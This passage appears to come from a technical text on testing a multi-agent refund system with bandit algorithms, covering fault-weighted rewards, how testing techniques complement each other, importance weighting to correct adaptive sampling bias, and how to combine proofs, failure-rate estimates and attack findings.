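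The reward should also reflect the cost of a failure. If rewording reveals a mistake in 10% of tests and each mistake would cost the shop $5, its average reward is $0.50 per test. If payment faults reveal a $120 mistake in 1% of tests, their average reward is $1.20. A bandit that only counts failures would choose rewording, which finds the cheaper mistakes.

Once simulated fraudsters discover that the agent accepts a doctored photograph, they can collect a reward for the same weakness hundreds of times. The shop can prevent this by rewarding only new faults, but it then needs a way to decide whether two failures have the same cause. An automated rule might group failures by the tools the agent used and the part of the policy it broke. Grouping them too broadly would hide new faults, while grouping them too narrowly would let the bandit keep collecting rewards for old ones.

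### Techniques that find different faults

The techniques that find the most faults individually may not form the best combination. Suppose rewording finds ten faults, an older set of scripted claims finds eight of the same ten, and tests with payment faults find three others. Adding the payment tests to rewording brings the total to 13, while adding the scripted claims finds nothing new, even though they find more faults on their own than the payment tests do.

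*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) found a similar effect in the related field of fault localization, the search for the lines of code that cause a known failure. A combination of techniques located 200% more faults on the first guess than the best single technique. Each technique's contribution did not depend only on how well it worked alone.

An ordinary bandit scores each technique by its own rewards, so it could easily keep both rewording and scripted claims even if they find the same faults. Rewarding only faults that no other technique has found would correct this. Guaranteeing each technique a minimum share, like the 5% in the experiments of Kruger and colleagues, also keeps a specialist technique available for when its kind of fault appears.

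Nor is the technique that finds the most faults always the one that makes the system most reliable, as Pietrantuono points out. Bertolino and colleagues define reliability as

$$R = 1 - \sum_{t \in F} p_t,$$

where $F$ is the set of inputs that cause a failure and $p_t$ is the probability that input $t$ occurs in use. If engineers repair 20 faults that each affect one refund in 100,000, reliability rises by 0.02 percentage points. Repairing a single fault that affects one refund in 100 raises it by a full point. The shop may still want to repair a rare fault first if it costs a great deal or a fraudster could trigger it at will.

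### Failure rates from adaptively chosen tests

As with tests bred to cause failures, the failure rate in a bandit's tests does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Spieker and Gotlieb's image classifier misclassified 46% of the pictures the bandit had changed but 27% of those with random changes.

A tester can sometimes correct for this. Suppose, as before, that the refund agent mishandles 10% of damage claims and 0.5% of other claims, and that damage claims make up 20% of the shop's traffic. Its true failure rate is 2.4%. A bandit notices the weakness and uses damage claims in 80% of its tests, so 8.1% of them fail. To recover the true rate, the tester weights each result by how often such a claim occurs in use, $p(x)$, relative to how often the bandit chose it, $q(x)$:

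$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Damage claims get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and other claims a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 1,000 tests with 80 failures among damage claims and one among the rest, the estimate is (80 × 0.25 + 1 × 4)/1,000 = 2.4%.

This correction needs a known, non-zero chance of choosing every kind of claim. EXP3 provides such probabilities, but UCB always picks the option with the highest score, so the other options have no chance at that step. The estimate also depends heavily on the claims that the bandit rarely picks. One of those claims failed; if none had, the estimate would have been 2.0%, and if two had, it would have been 2.8%.

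A less obvious bias affects the techniques' recorded averages. Suppose a technique reveals a failure in half of all tests, and the tester tries it a second time only if the first try reveals one. The recorded average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The expected average is therefore 0.375, even though the true rate is 0.5. The bias arises because an unlucky first try ends the testing, while a lucky one leads to a second test that may correct it. A bandit similarly tries a technique less often after poor results, so it tends to underestimate the techniques it has abandoned.

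The safest solution is to keep two sets of tests. With 500 tests available per update, the shop could draw 300 claims at random from real traffic and use only these to estimate the failure rate. Of the other 200 tests, it could reserve 20 for each technique, 60 in all, and let the bandit assign the remaining 140. The random claims will reveal fewer failures per test, but only they give a simple estimate of how often customers will meet a failure.

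### Combining proofs, failure rates and attacks

After testing, the shop may have a proof that it never refunds an order twice, an estimated failure rate of 2.4% and a list of nine ways to defraud it. These results do not combine into a single score, which Farrell and colleagues regard as an open problem. They ask whether different techniques give different levels of confidence, whether anyone can express the overall confidence as a number, and whether the techniques check the same property.

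A partial answer is possible when one result supports an assumption behind another. The proof about double refunds assumes that the payment records are correct. If the shop checks 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 are wrong. If the proof is sound and has no other weak assumptions, the rate of double refunds is below that figure too.

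Under several assumptions, adding the limits on each agent's failure rate gives a limit for the team. Suppose tests show that at most 2% of the customer-service agent's summaries are inaccurate, and that the fraud-check agent misses at most 5% of fraudulent claims when the summary is accurate. If the 2% limit also holds for fraudulent claims, the team misses at most 7% of them. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%. The limits can be added even if the two kinds of mistake tend to occur together, which helps because agents that adapt to each other rarely fail independently.

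Engineers can also use the results of one technique to improve another without any arithmetic. Farrell and colleagues include a case study in which researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments to check a robot that hands table legs to a person. The researchers used the results of one technique to correct the models or requirements of the others. Similarly, the refund team could use the record of an attack that causes a double refund to help find the false assumption in the proof.

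Agreement between techniques is weaker evidence if they share a mistake. The shop's tests with payment faults and with simulated fraudsters may use the same simulated payment provider. If that provider never confirms a payment after first reporting a failure, neither technique can show what the agent would do when a real provider does. The shop should therefore compare what each technique assumes about the world outside the team before counting two clean results as independent evidence.
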